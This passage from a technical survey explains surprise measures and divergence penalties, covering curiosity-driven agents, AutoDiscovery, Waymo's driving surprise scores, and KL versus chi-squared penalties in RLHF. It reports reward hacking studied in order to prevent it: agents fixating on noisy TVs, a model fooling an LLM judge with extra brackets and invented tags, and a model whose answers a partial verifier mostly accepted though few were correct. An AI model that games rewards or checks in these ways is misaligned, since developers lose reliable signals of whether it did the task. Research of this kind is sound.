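Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the next picture will be snow, and that an ordinary programme would almost never look like snow. When snow appears, the viewer becomes almost certain that the signal has gone, and the Bayesian surprise is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. The next picture has different dots but doesn't change this belief, so its Bayesian surprise is almost zero, although its surprisal is still 10,000 bits.

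The reference distribution is the viewer's prior, so an engineer who had unplugged the aerial would not be surprised even by the first picture of snow. Surprise also depends on which hypotheses the viewer considers. An encrypted film can look exactly like snow, and a viewer who has never thought of encryption will soon find it boring. Baldi warns that low surprise doesn't show that the observer has a good model.

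Baldi put the earlier beliefs first in the divergence, which changes the numbers but not his answer to the puzzle. If a belief rises from 50% to 99%, the surprise is 2.33 bits in Baldi's version and 0.92 bits in the version above.

### Agents in front of a noisy screen

Many tasks reward an agent only at the end, such as when it reaches the exit of a maze, and an agent that moves at random may never get there. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, therefore rewarded agents for observations that they predicted badly:

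reward = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

This reward is surprisal, with the agent's own prediction model as the reference. Agents using one version of it, without access to the game score, outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games tested.

The reward fails when something in the environment is truly random. Suppose a television in the maze switches to one of 1,000 channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. Even a perfect model can give each channel a probability of only 1/1000, so the agent will always earn about 10 bits per press, but it earns nothing in a corridor that the model has learned to predict. Burda and colleagues put a television that the agent could control into a maze with nine rooms. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024)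 treats this noisy-TV problem as a case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

The problem is as old as the method. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), it emerged soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction errors as rewards, and his solution in 1991 was to reward errors that shrink over time. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, show that several such rewards have the same form:

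reward = current prediction error − baseline

The original method uses a baseline of zero, which is correct if the agent could eventually predict everything. Schmidhuber's correction uses the error on the same observation after one more training step as the baseline. Bhaskara and Wang train a second network, the critic, to estimate the baseline as the error that will remain once the model has learned all it can.

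They compared these rewards in a grid of 900 squares. Half the squares always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and the others showed a new random pattern at every visit. A model does best on a random pattern by predicting one half for every pixel, which gives an error of 7.07. The table shows the errors on the learnable squares after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

| How the agent chose its moves | Baseline | Final error |
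|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Zero | 7.11 |
| Improvement after one training step | Error after that step | 2.94 |
| At random | None | 2.35 |
| Curiosity-Critic | Critic's estimate of the remaining error | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic with the answer supplied | True remaining error | 1.74 |

The agent that pursued prediction error spent nearly all its time on the random squares and learned almost nothing about the others. Its reward on a random square stayed near 7, while the critic's baseline would have reduced it to about zero. Schmidhuber's correction helped a lot, but the agent using it still did worse than one that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the correction's baseline, which comes from a single noisy observation.

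What counts as noise also depends on the network. A small network may never learn a pattern that a larger one could, so the critic will count the remaining error as irreducible and steer the agent elsewhere. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an efficient use of limited capacity, which is reasonable if the network won't be enlarged.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) use the error they would expect from the model before its last update as the baseline, and reward the agent when its model's error is lower. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that this reward is at least proportional to the Bayesian surprise, meaning the information gained about the model's parameters. They also prove that the reward is zero exactly when that gain is zero. The proportional result is a lower bound, so a larger reward doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned more.

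Their results also show that this repair can reduce exploration. In a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, agents rewarded for learning progress visited 76.5% of the possible states, while agents rewarded for prediction errors about things they could control visited 90.9%. When the researchers added an action that replaced the observation with random numbers, coverage fell to 67.0% for learning progress and 12.8% for prediction error. A baseline of zero can thus be the better choice in a predictable world. Learning progress could also lead an agent to give up on a difficult pattern before its model has begun to improve.

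Other methods reward novelty. In random network distillation, one network learns to imitate a second, fixed network with random settings, and the agent earns a reward where the imitation is poor. The imitation improves on inputs the agent has seen often. In the grid experiment, this method had a final error of 2.22 when its input was the agent's location, but 6.84 when its input was the pattern on the square. The number of locations was limited, but the agent could always encounter new patterns. *BAMDP Shaping* describes a similar problem with a fix that would lead an agent to ignore a screen flipping between a few preset pictures, but could leave it stuck in front of a screen that keeps showing new ones.

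### Searching for results that surprise a language model

AutoDiscovery, a system from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI, uses surprise to choose research questions. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, give it a dataset but no question to answer. The system then repeats these steps:

1. A language model proposes an experiment on the data and a hypothesis about the result.
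2. The system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true.
3. The model writes and runs the analysis in Python, then checks it.
4. The system shows the model the result and asks 30 more times.
5. It scores the change in belief and chooses an earlier hypothesis to build on. It favours lines of inquiry that have produced surprises but sometimes tries neglected ones.

If the model answers "true" k₁ times before the result and k₂ times after it, its average belief moves from (1 + k₁)/32 to (1 + k₁ + k₂)/62. The original version counted a surprise whenever this average crossed 50%.

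That rule could miss large changes and count small ones. Suppose the model answers "true" 27 times before the result and 6 times after it. Its belief falls from 88% to 55%, but the change doesn't count. If the answers go from 16 to 13, its belief falls only from 53% to 48%, yet that change counts. In February 2026 Agarwal and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the change in average belief. They also let researchers set how much weight the new evidence gets, so the beliefs after the experiment depend partly on that choice.

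Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than rival search methods. Surprise was measured relative to the model, so the researchers also collected human ratings. Three people rated each of 1,620 hypotheses pooled from searches guided by four different rewards.

| Reward that guided the search | Share of findings that surprised people |
|---|---|
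| Bayesian surprise | 67% |
| Model's answer to whether the hypothesis is useful | 21% |
| Model's answer to whether it is interesting | 15% |
| Model's answer to whether it is surprising | 11% |

Measuring the change in the model's beliefs therefore worked far better than asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising. This is good evidence that the score captures a sense of surprise that people share.

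It is weaker evidence that the findings were new to science. The paper calls the raters domain experts, but they were people recruited through the survey platform Prolific who had a master's degree or doctorate in science, mathematics, computing or engineering. A doctorate in engineering was enough, whatever the dataset was about. They typically spent about 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. Among those who described themselves as highly familiar with the dataset and its field, the figure for Bayesian surprise was 62%. (It was 64% and 66% in the less familiar groups, so the overall 67% presumably comes from a different calculation.)

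A discovery published after the model's training data ends may surprise the model even though specialists already know it. Conversely, if the model already believes something that specialists would reject, an experiment that confirms it will produce no surprise, and the search will move on. The human study can't show how often this happens, because people rated only hypotheses that had surprised the model. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that surprising the model is only a proxy for novelty to humans, and suggest adding published literature to the calculation. That would bring the reference closer to what specialists know, but the search would still pass over correct beliefs that the model holds and nobody has published.

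### Surprise after the first discovery

AutoDiscovery also kept the same reference distribution throughout a search. Suppose the model gives a 20% chance that richer families in a dataset save less, and the analysis raises this to 90%. The system then tests the same claim for families with children. If it queries the model without mentioning the first result, the model's estimate may again jump from 20% to 90%, so the second result would count as equally surprising even though the first gave reason to expect it.

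Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its belief. If those findings raise the belief about families with children to 80%, the result moves it by 10 points, less than the 30 they required for a surprise.

In searches of 200 hypotheses, the original method recorded 85.1 surprises on average, and the new reference reduced that average by 31.8, or about 37%. The paper describes these 31.8 surprises as spurious, but the figure is a net change. About 53.5% of the original surprises disappeared, while new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared, which the paper attributes to misleading evidence.

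Expert judgments give a somewhat lower estimate. Experts in neuroscience and social science reviewed hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had scored as surprising, alongside similar earlier findings. They judged the earlier findings informative about 13 of 44 hypotheses in neuroscience (30%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). The samples are small, but the results support the basic complaint.

Counting only the findings that are still surprising under the updated beliefs is a better way to count discoveries. That number stayed almost the same when Agarwal and colleagues changed only the reference in the reward, but rose by about 31% when they also changed how the system selected hypotheses. The new procedure discards duplicates, skips hypotheses that earlier findings have already made much more or less believable, and favours subjects far from those already explored.

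A third system uses a list of weighted formulas as its reference instead of asking a language model for its beliefs. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and Choi, 2026), a language model proposes families of formulas, and a separate program fits them to the data and weights them by the evidence. The system then chooses the experiment with the highest expected information gain about the formulas and their parameters. On four benchmarks, it predicted outcomes more accurately than other scientific agents built on language models. A researcher can inspect the list, but a formula that the language model never proposes has no weight.

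### Traffic that breaks a driver's expectations

Surprise matters on the road because drivers have little time to react to the unexpected. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) developed surprise scores at Waymo, which operates automated vehicles. They trained a model on real traffic to predict where each road user will be over the next few seconds. They score surprise by comparing a prediction made a moment ago with a new one for the same future time.

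Ordinary Bayesian surprise is too sensitive to identify what would startle a driver. Suppose a car ahead has its turn signal on. Its driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten the signal, and the driver behind is prepared for both. Learning which is true changes the second driver's beliefs a great deal, so Bayesian surprise is high, but it shouldn't startle them.

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues designed *antithesis surprise* to ignore this kind of information. It uses the same formula as Bayesian surprise but keeps only outcomes x that meet two conditions:

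−log P(x) > H(P) and P(x | new evidence) > P(x)

The first condition requires an unexpected outcome, defined as one whose surprisal is above the average for the earlier prediction P. The second requires the new evidence to have made that outcome more likely. The table applies both scores to an invented example.

| | Stays in lane | Changes lane | Brakes hard | Bayesian surprise | Antithesis surprise |
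|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier prediction | 50% | 49% | 1% | | |
| After the car starts to move over | 1% | 98% | 1% | 0.92 bits | 0 |
| After its brake lights come on | 1% | 1% | 98% | 6.37 bits | 6.48 bits |

The lane change was within expectations, so it scores zero even though the prediction has changed sharply. The braking scores highly on both measures.

In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), Dinparastdjadid and colleagues propose using such scores to identify traffic conflicts. Researchers usually look for vehicles that come close to colliding, but a cyclist may deliberately pass just behind a moving car without danger. Requiring surprise as well as closeness could remove such false alarms. In their summary, they say that the combination can identify conflicts accurately, but the paper doesn't test this. It applies the scores to two recorded events, a car cutting in and a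 car stopping suddenly during a turn, and shows that they peak at about the right moments.

The scores could also help measure a driver's response time. In a laboratory the clock starts when a light comes on, but on the road there is often no clear starting point. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues suggest starting the clock when surprising evidence first appears. That moment depends on the age of the earlier prediction with which the new one is compared. In both recorded events, using an older prediction made the surprise begin sooner. If a driver brakes at 6.0 seconds and the surprise begins at 5.0 seconds under one setting and 4.6 under another, the response time is 1.0 or 1.4 seconds. Anyone who uses the score to decide whether a driver reacted too slowly should therefore fix the age of the earlier prediction beforehand.

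*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) uses a different reference, the motion that a driver intended. When one car swerves and a neighbouring driver brakes, that driver's departure from the intended speed indicates surprise. Intended motion can differ from what observers expect, as when a driver suddenly makes a long-planned turn and surprises the drivers behind.

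### A model, a person or a norm

An exploring agent's own model is the right reference because the agent explores to improve that model. It doesn't matter whether a person would find the screen interesting. AutoDiscovery also measures changes in a model's beliefs, but its users want results that are new to people, so the model stands in for a research community. Comparing the model with specialists can test how well it does this.

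The road scores use a model's predictions in place of a driver's expectations. These don't match exactly, because Waymo's model predicts from what the vehicle's sensors record, and a driver stuck behind a lorry may see much less. Researchers could check the model against when real drivers brake or look up. But Dinparastdjadid and colleagues also propose using the scores to judge how well automated vehicles drive. An automated vehicle then scores well if it does what the model predicts, so a description of ordinary traffic becomes a standard for good driving.

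A different model of the expected driver could reverse the conclusion. Suppose an automated vehicle approaches a traffic light that has just turned amber, with time to stop safely. One model comes from a city where 10% of drivers stop in this situation, and another from a city where 60% do. The table shows the antithesis surprise once the vehicle's choice is 99% certain.

| | Vehicle stops | Vehicle drives through |
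|---|---|---|
| Model from the first city | 3.3 bits | 0 |
| Model from the second city | 0 | 1.3 bits |

The first model makes stopping look like bad driving, and the second makes driving through look worse. Whichever model matches local drivers is the better reference for estimating the risk that the car behind will run into a vehicle that stops, even if those drivers have bad habits, because they are the ones who have to react. Its score is a poor measure of whether the vehicle should have stopped, which depends on the law and on what is safe for everyone at the junction. An evaluator could report surprise separately from a check against the traffic rules, so that a vehicle doesn't lose marks for obeying them.

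The evaluator should also keep the expected-driver model fixed when comparing versions of a vehicle. If a company retrains that model on traffic that includes more of its own vehicles, their driving will become less surprising under the model, and their scores can improve even if they drive the same way as before.

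## The divergence penalty in training from human feedback

Waymo's surprise scores compare a vehicle's driving with a model of ordinary traffic after the vehicle has acted. Chatbot developers make a similar comparison during training, and it changes what the chatbot learns. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a base model to imitate good replies that people wrote. People then compare pairs of the new model's replies, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to score the preferred reply higher. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to produce replies with high scores.

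The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what people want. It is most reliable for replies like the ones people compared, and a chatbot trained only to maximise it can learn to write nonsense that scores well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, typically the model before reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists KL divergence as the most popular form of this penalty as of 2026.

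### The optimum and the reference as a prior

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives reply y to a certain prompt, and let r(y) be the proxy reward. Training tries to maximise

E_π[r(y)] − β D(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, developers often estimate the penalty by adding up β(log π − log π_ref) over the tokens of replies that the policy itself generates. The reward usually arrives at the end of the reply.

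The best possible policy for this objective has a simple formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the formula, solve it for r(y), which gives β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z, and substitute this into the objective. The result is

β log Z − β D(π‖π*)

Only the divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The theorem in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also requires the reference to cover every reply the trained policy might give.

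The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood, and the optimum as the posterior. A reply's final probability therefore depends on both the reference and the reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, a sound one with a reward of 1 and an exploitative one that gets a reward of 3 because of a flaw in the reward model.

| Probability of the exploit under the reference | Under the optimum, β = 0.5 | Under the optimum, β = 0.25 |
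|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 23% |

With β = 0.5, the extra reward of 2 multiplies the odds of the exploit by e⁴, or about 55. That nearly makes up for odds of 1 to 99 but not for odds of 1 to 9,999. Halving β squares the factor to about 3,000. Doubling every reward would have the same effect, so a reported β means little without the scale of the rewards. (Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, because Z absorbs it.)

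The arithmetic would be the same if the reply with a reward of 3 were a brilliant answer instead of an exploit. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection about image generators. If two pictures have equal rewards but the reference rarely produces one of them, the optimal policy will rarely produce it either. And a reference policy is usually far from the best one available.

The penalty also averages over the trained policy's own replies, so it can stay small even when the policy stops giving many of the reference's replies. If the policy drops replies that make up half of the reference's probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, the KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats, even if the dropped replies included all the best ones.

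### Over-optimisation curves

The standard measurements of how far training can push a proxy reward come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Paying people to judge enough replies would have been too expensive, so the study used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of replies, and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from its choices. Gao and colleagues then optimised chatbots against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

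They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n*, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n doesn't change the model, but it does change the distribution of replies, and its divergence from the reference follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the fraction of the reference's replies that score lower than a given reply. If there are no ties, choosing the best of n makes that reply n·u^(n−1) times as likely as it is under the reference. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen replies gives the formula. Choosing the best of 1,000 replies gives a KL of 5.9 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10.0 nats.

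The proxy reward kept rising as optimisation continued, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL, two curves fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Whatever their values, the best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at e², or about 7.4, times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, so the formula predicted results beyond the data used to choose it. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger chatbot gained less from the same proxy but reached its peak at almost the same KL.

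Bakshi and Bose (2026) explain in *Goodhart in the Planner* why the square root appears. Near the reference, the gain in reward grows in proportion to 1/β and the KL in proportion to 1/β², so the gain grows with the square root of the KL. The initial slope of the true reward depends on how strongly the proxy and the true reward correlate over the reference's outputs. They also prove that, for policies of the form π*, true reward rises with further optimisation exactly as long as the proxy and the true reward correlate positively under the current policy. It begins to fall when the proxy starts to misrank the outputs the policy now favours.

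Their own experiments used simulated robots that search for plans with a high learned reward. Searching harder cut the true return by as much as 76%, even though the reward models still correctly predicted 75% to 97% of held-out preference labels. That accuracy is averaged over the wrong distribution for judging how the reward models perform under search, because the search concentrates on plans that are rare in the labeled data.

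### Why KL can't compare methods

Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL than best-of-n, both by the time gold reward peaked and as it then declined. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

The reason is that KL counts every change in the distribution of replies, whether or not it affects their quality. Suppose a chatbot used to choose evenly between two synonyms at ten places in a reply, and training makes it always choose the same one. No reader would care, but each place adds 0.69 nats, for a total of 6.9, which is more than the KL from picking the best of 1,000 replies. In the example with two replies, raising the exploit's probability from 1% to 36% adds only about 1 nat.

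In one experiment, Gao and colleagues varied β and found that a stronger penalty made training settle earlier, but the gold reward at a given KL was no better than without a penalty. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping training early, though they cautioned that this result could be sensitive to other training settings. The gold model is a substitute for people, so the curves leave out any mismatch between what people choose in a comparison and what they want.

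### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL is not always safe, although the curves might suggest it is. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a reply and X is the reward model's error. Whether a small KL is safe then depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, for example if that probability is proportional to 1/t³.

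If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference and has a finite average, then some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL as close to zero as you like. The proof constructs one:

1. Pick a threshold t. Under the reference, a reply's reward exceeds t with a tiny probability F(t).
2. Scale up all those replies equally until their total probability is c/t, and scale down the others to make room.
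3. The average proxy reward rises by roughly c or more, because a fraction c/t of replies now have rewards above t.
4. The KL is about (c/t) log[(c/t)/F(t)]. For a heavy tail, log[1/F(t)] grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t increases.

The table shows the KL needed to raise the average reward by about 10 or more in this way.

| Threshold t | Share of replies above it | KL if F(t) = 1/t³ | KL if F(t) = e^(−t) |
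|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the reward error has a heavy tail, the policy behaves exactly like the reference almost all the time and very rarely gives a reply whose reward error is enormous. If the true utility V has a light tail, its average must approach the reference's as the KL goes to zero, so the policy gains no true utility in the limit. Increasing β doesn't help. For a heavy-tailed reward, the constant Z in the formula for the optimum is infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

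When the proxy reward is light-tailed, a limit on KL also limits the average reward, and any gain disappears as the KL goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility is light-tailed but has no upper limit, the optimum's true utility grows without bound as β shrinks. They find the same difference between heavy and light tails when they replace the KL penalty with a rule that accepts only replies above a proxy-reward threshold.

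The paper then tested two open reward models. One, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 replies from a Llama chatbot, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve, which is light-tailed. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. Because sampling rarely finds extremes, the paper also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it for 1% of replies would add 13.35 nats of divergence, as much as choosing the best of about 1.7 million replies. It would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

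This is reassuring about those two models, though the search covered only a minute part of the possible sequences. A light tail is also not enough to prevent over-optimisation, since the reward models in the 2022 experiments suffered from it anyway. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and utility are not independent in practice. In one of their examples, utility follows a bell curve and the proxy makes errors only on replies within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are unbiased and light-tailed, but large enough that nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre replies. As selection for high scores gets stronger, utility therefore settles at no more than one standard deviation above average.

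The theorem also does not mean that training will find the policy it constructs. Kwa and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning will more often raise both reward and KL. Capping the reward would rule out the problem but can introduce another error. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

### When the reference moves

A penalty towards a fixed reference can come to dominate long training runs, because the policy keeps moving away from it. In 2025 Liu and colleagues proposed resetting the reference, which means replacing it from time to time with the current policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out what this does to the optimum. Each round multiplies the previous policy by exp(r/β), so after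 k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

This is the optimum for the original reference with a weaker penalty, β/k. In the example where the reference gave the exploit 0.01% and β is 0.5, three rounds are enough to make it the usual reply:

| Round | Probability of the exploit | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.02 nats | 0.02 nats |
| 2 | 23% | 0.66 nats | 1.58 nats |
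| 3 | 94% | 1.18 nats | 8.46 nats |

On this argument, resets should offer nothing that a smaller β doesn't. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training small models to summarise Reddit posts, again with a gold reward model as the judge. These are the shares of summaries that the judge preferred to the dataset's own:

| Model | Fixed reference, tuned penalty | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
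| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The proxy reward was close to what the formula predicts. With β = 0.3, the policy after five resets had a similar proxy reward to one trained with a fixed reference and β = 0.06, but the reset policy's gold reward was significantly higher. Using a lower β from the start didn't reproduce this gain, and lowering β step by step during training reproduced only part of it.

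The formula describes where training would end if every round ran to completion, but not the path training takes. Ackermann and colleagues think the path matters because resets lead to flatter regions, where small changes to the model's parameters barely affect its reward. Within each round, the gradient kept shrinking after the reward had levelled off, and the reward model's errors on the policy's replies shrank with it. Penalising the size of the gradient directly, with no KL penalty, did better still on a second task, following general instructions. On that task, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest model but worse for the two larger ones, by 49.2% to 52.8% for the model with 3 billion parameters.

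These results come from small models and point in different directions, so they don't establish resets as a general improvement.

Resets also weaken the original reason for choosing the reference. The model from before reinforcement learning is a sensible reference because people compared its replies, so the reward model should be most accurate near it. A later policy lacks this justification unless people compare its replies too. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model at each of k stages. Under simplifying assumptions, this adds b d log k to their curve for reinforcement learning, so regular relabelling should help more the further training goes.

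### Reasoning models and reported KL

Many developers of reasoning models now train on problems whose answers a program can check against the correct ones. Some have dropped the KL penalty in this training. Ackermann and colleagues give the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and note that the Kimi team kept the penalty to stabilise training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Hu and colleagues, who improved reasoning at scale with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty.

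Whether it is safe to train without the penalty depends on how easily the model can fool the check. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. With a rule-based check, it reached 72.9% accuracy without a penalty and 72.4% with one. When another language model judged the answers instead, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty, but reached 55.5% with one. In a similar run without the penalty, a smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented tags.

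As a compromise, He et al. train image generators with a reference that they update periodically, and they apply the penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures whose proxy reward is suspiciously high compared with the scores from other reward models.

Even without a KL penalty, training usually limits how far the policy can move in a single update. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) distinguishes this limit, which uses the current policy as its reference, from the penalty for diverging from the initial model. The limit slows the policy but doesn't stop it from moving far from the initial model over thousands of updates.

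A reported KL is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer says which policy it was measured from. In the example with resets, a KL of 1.18 nats from the latest reference corresponded to 8.46 nats from the original. The figure also depends on which prompts it is averaged over and how long the replies are, since 0.01 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over a 2,000-token reply. If training used no penalty, the KL was only measured afterwards, and nothing in the objective kept it low. For a model that has been through resets, the KL from the original policy is more informative, and developers can compute it if they keep a copy of that policy.

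### A limit on departure, not on error

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out what the penalty guarantees when a program accepts or rejects each answer. Let p be the probability that the program accepts an answer, and let K be the KL from the reference. In an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps, p − βK never falls. If training starts at the reference, where K is zero and the acceptance rate is p₀, then since p can't exceed 1,

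K ≤ (1 − p₀)/β

A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the probability of a wrong but accepted answer can change:

change in the probability of accepted errors ≤ √(K/2)

Suppose the reference passes 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, K can be at most 4 nats, and the second limit is 1.41, which has no effect because a probability can't change by more than 1. For this limit to guarantee a change of no more than 5 percentage points, β would have to be at least 80. These are worst-case figures, and real training may do much better, but they show that closeness to the reference guarantees little at ordinary penalty strengths.

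If the program accepts both a correct answer and a wrong one, they get the same reward, and the optimum keeps them in the same ratio as the reference. If the reference gives the wrong answer 70% of the time and the correct one 30% of the time, that ratio stays the same at every β. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that no penalty relying only on the program's verdicts and the reference can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. If the correct answers and the accepted errors swapped places, the verdicts, the reference and the penalty would all be the same, so training would proceed identically. Any update that removes errors in one case therefore removes correct answers in the other.

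Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules. A program checked only the last two digits of each answer, and each prompt included a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the program accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they also used the true correctness of a quarter of the accepted answers to adjust the training updates, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

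This supports the *Wasserstein* paper's view that a KL penalty limits the damage from a bad proxy but "does not repair the proxy itself". The penalty is still worth having when the reference rarely makes the error in question, as in the 0.01% exploit.

### Chi-squared penalties

Some researchers would keep a penalty but replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) [π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1]²

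Chi-squared penalises large increases in the probability of rare replies much more severely than KL does, because it grows with the ratio π/π_ref rather than with the ratio's logarithm. Raising a reply's probability from 1% to 36% gives a KL of about 1.0 nats and a chi-squared of 12. If the reply starts at 0.01%, the KL rises to only 2.7 nats, but the chi-squared rises to about 1,300.

The optimum changes from an exponential function of reward to a linear one. With a penalty of (λ/2)χ², it is

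π*(y) = π_ref(y) max(0, (r(y) − c)/λ)

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. For small changes, (λ/2)χ² with λ = 0.5 is nearly the same as the KL penalty with β = 0.5, which allows a fair comparison on the earlier example. The chi-squared optimum gives the exploit about 5% of the time if the reference gave it 1%, and 0.05% if the reference gave it 0.01%. The corresponding figures for KL were 36% and 0.5%.

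Bakshi and Bose give the clearest reason for this choice. Let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy's error over outputs drawn from the reference. For any new policy,

true gain ≥ proxy gain − σ√χ²

and no tighter guarantee is possible if σ is all one knows about the error. If the proxy reward rises by 0.8, σ is 1 and χ² is 0.25, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.3. They also prove that no policy can guarantee a gain once σ is as large as the standard deviation of the proxy's own scores.

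This also rules out the construction with the 1/t³ tail. Moving a probability of c/t above the threshold gives a chi-squared of about c²t, which grows with t while the KL goes to zero. But this depends on σ being finite. If the tail falls only as 1/t^1.5, the error has a finite mean but an infinite standard deviation, and the chi-squared of the same construction goes to zero along with the KL.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach a similar conclusion for training on a fixed set of human comparisons. They change one function in direct preference optimisation, a method that uses the formula for π* to train a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The change adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. They prove that the number of comparisons needed then depends on how well the reference covers a good policy, rather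 than every policy that training might produce. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) cites this mixed penalty as a stronger defence against over-optimisation than KL alone.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy, which serves as the reference. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but optimising it can break the correlation. The paper proves that a chi-squared penalty gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty.

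They also compare how often each policy reaches each situation, not just what it chooses there. A car that is slightly more likely to brake at any moment makes nearly the same choices as the base policy, but one stop can cause a jam that the base policy would never have encountered. In tests on traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF, this kind of penalty led to higher true reward than the usual one, and chi-squared was generally less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues point out that comparing how often policies reach situations doesn't by itself fix KL's weakness with heavy tails.

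Chi-squared penalties suppress good unfamiliar replies as strongly as they suppress exploits, so they suit cases where a mistake does more harm than a missed improvement. In the robot experiments, Bakshi and Bose estimated σ from 100 pairs of plans ranked by their true return and set the penalty accordingly. This was the safest fix they tried, but on two tasks where search was harmful, the robots got only 86% to 94% of the return they would have got by following the reference without search. On a deployed robot, a person would have to rank the plans, and if that person shares the reward model's bias, the estimate of σ will be too low.

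## Keeping an agent close to an imitation of trusted people

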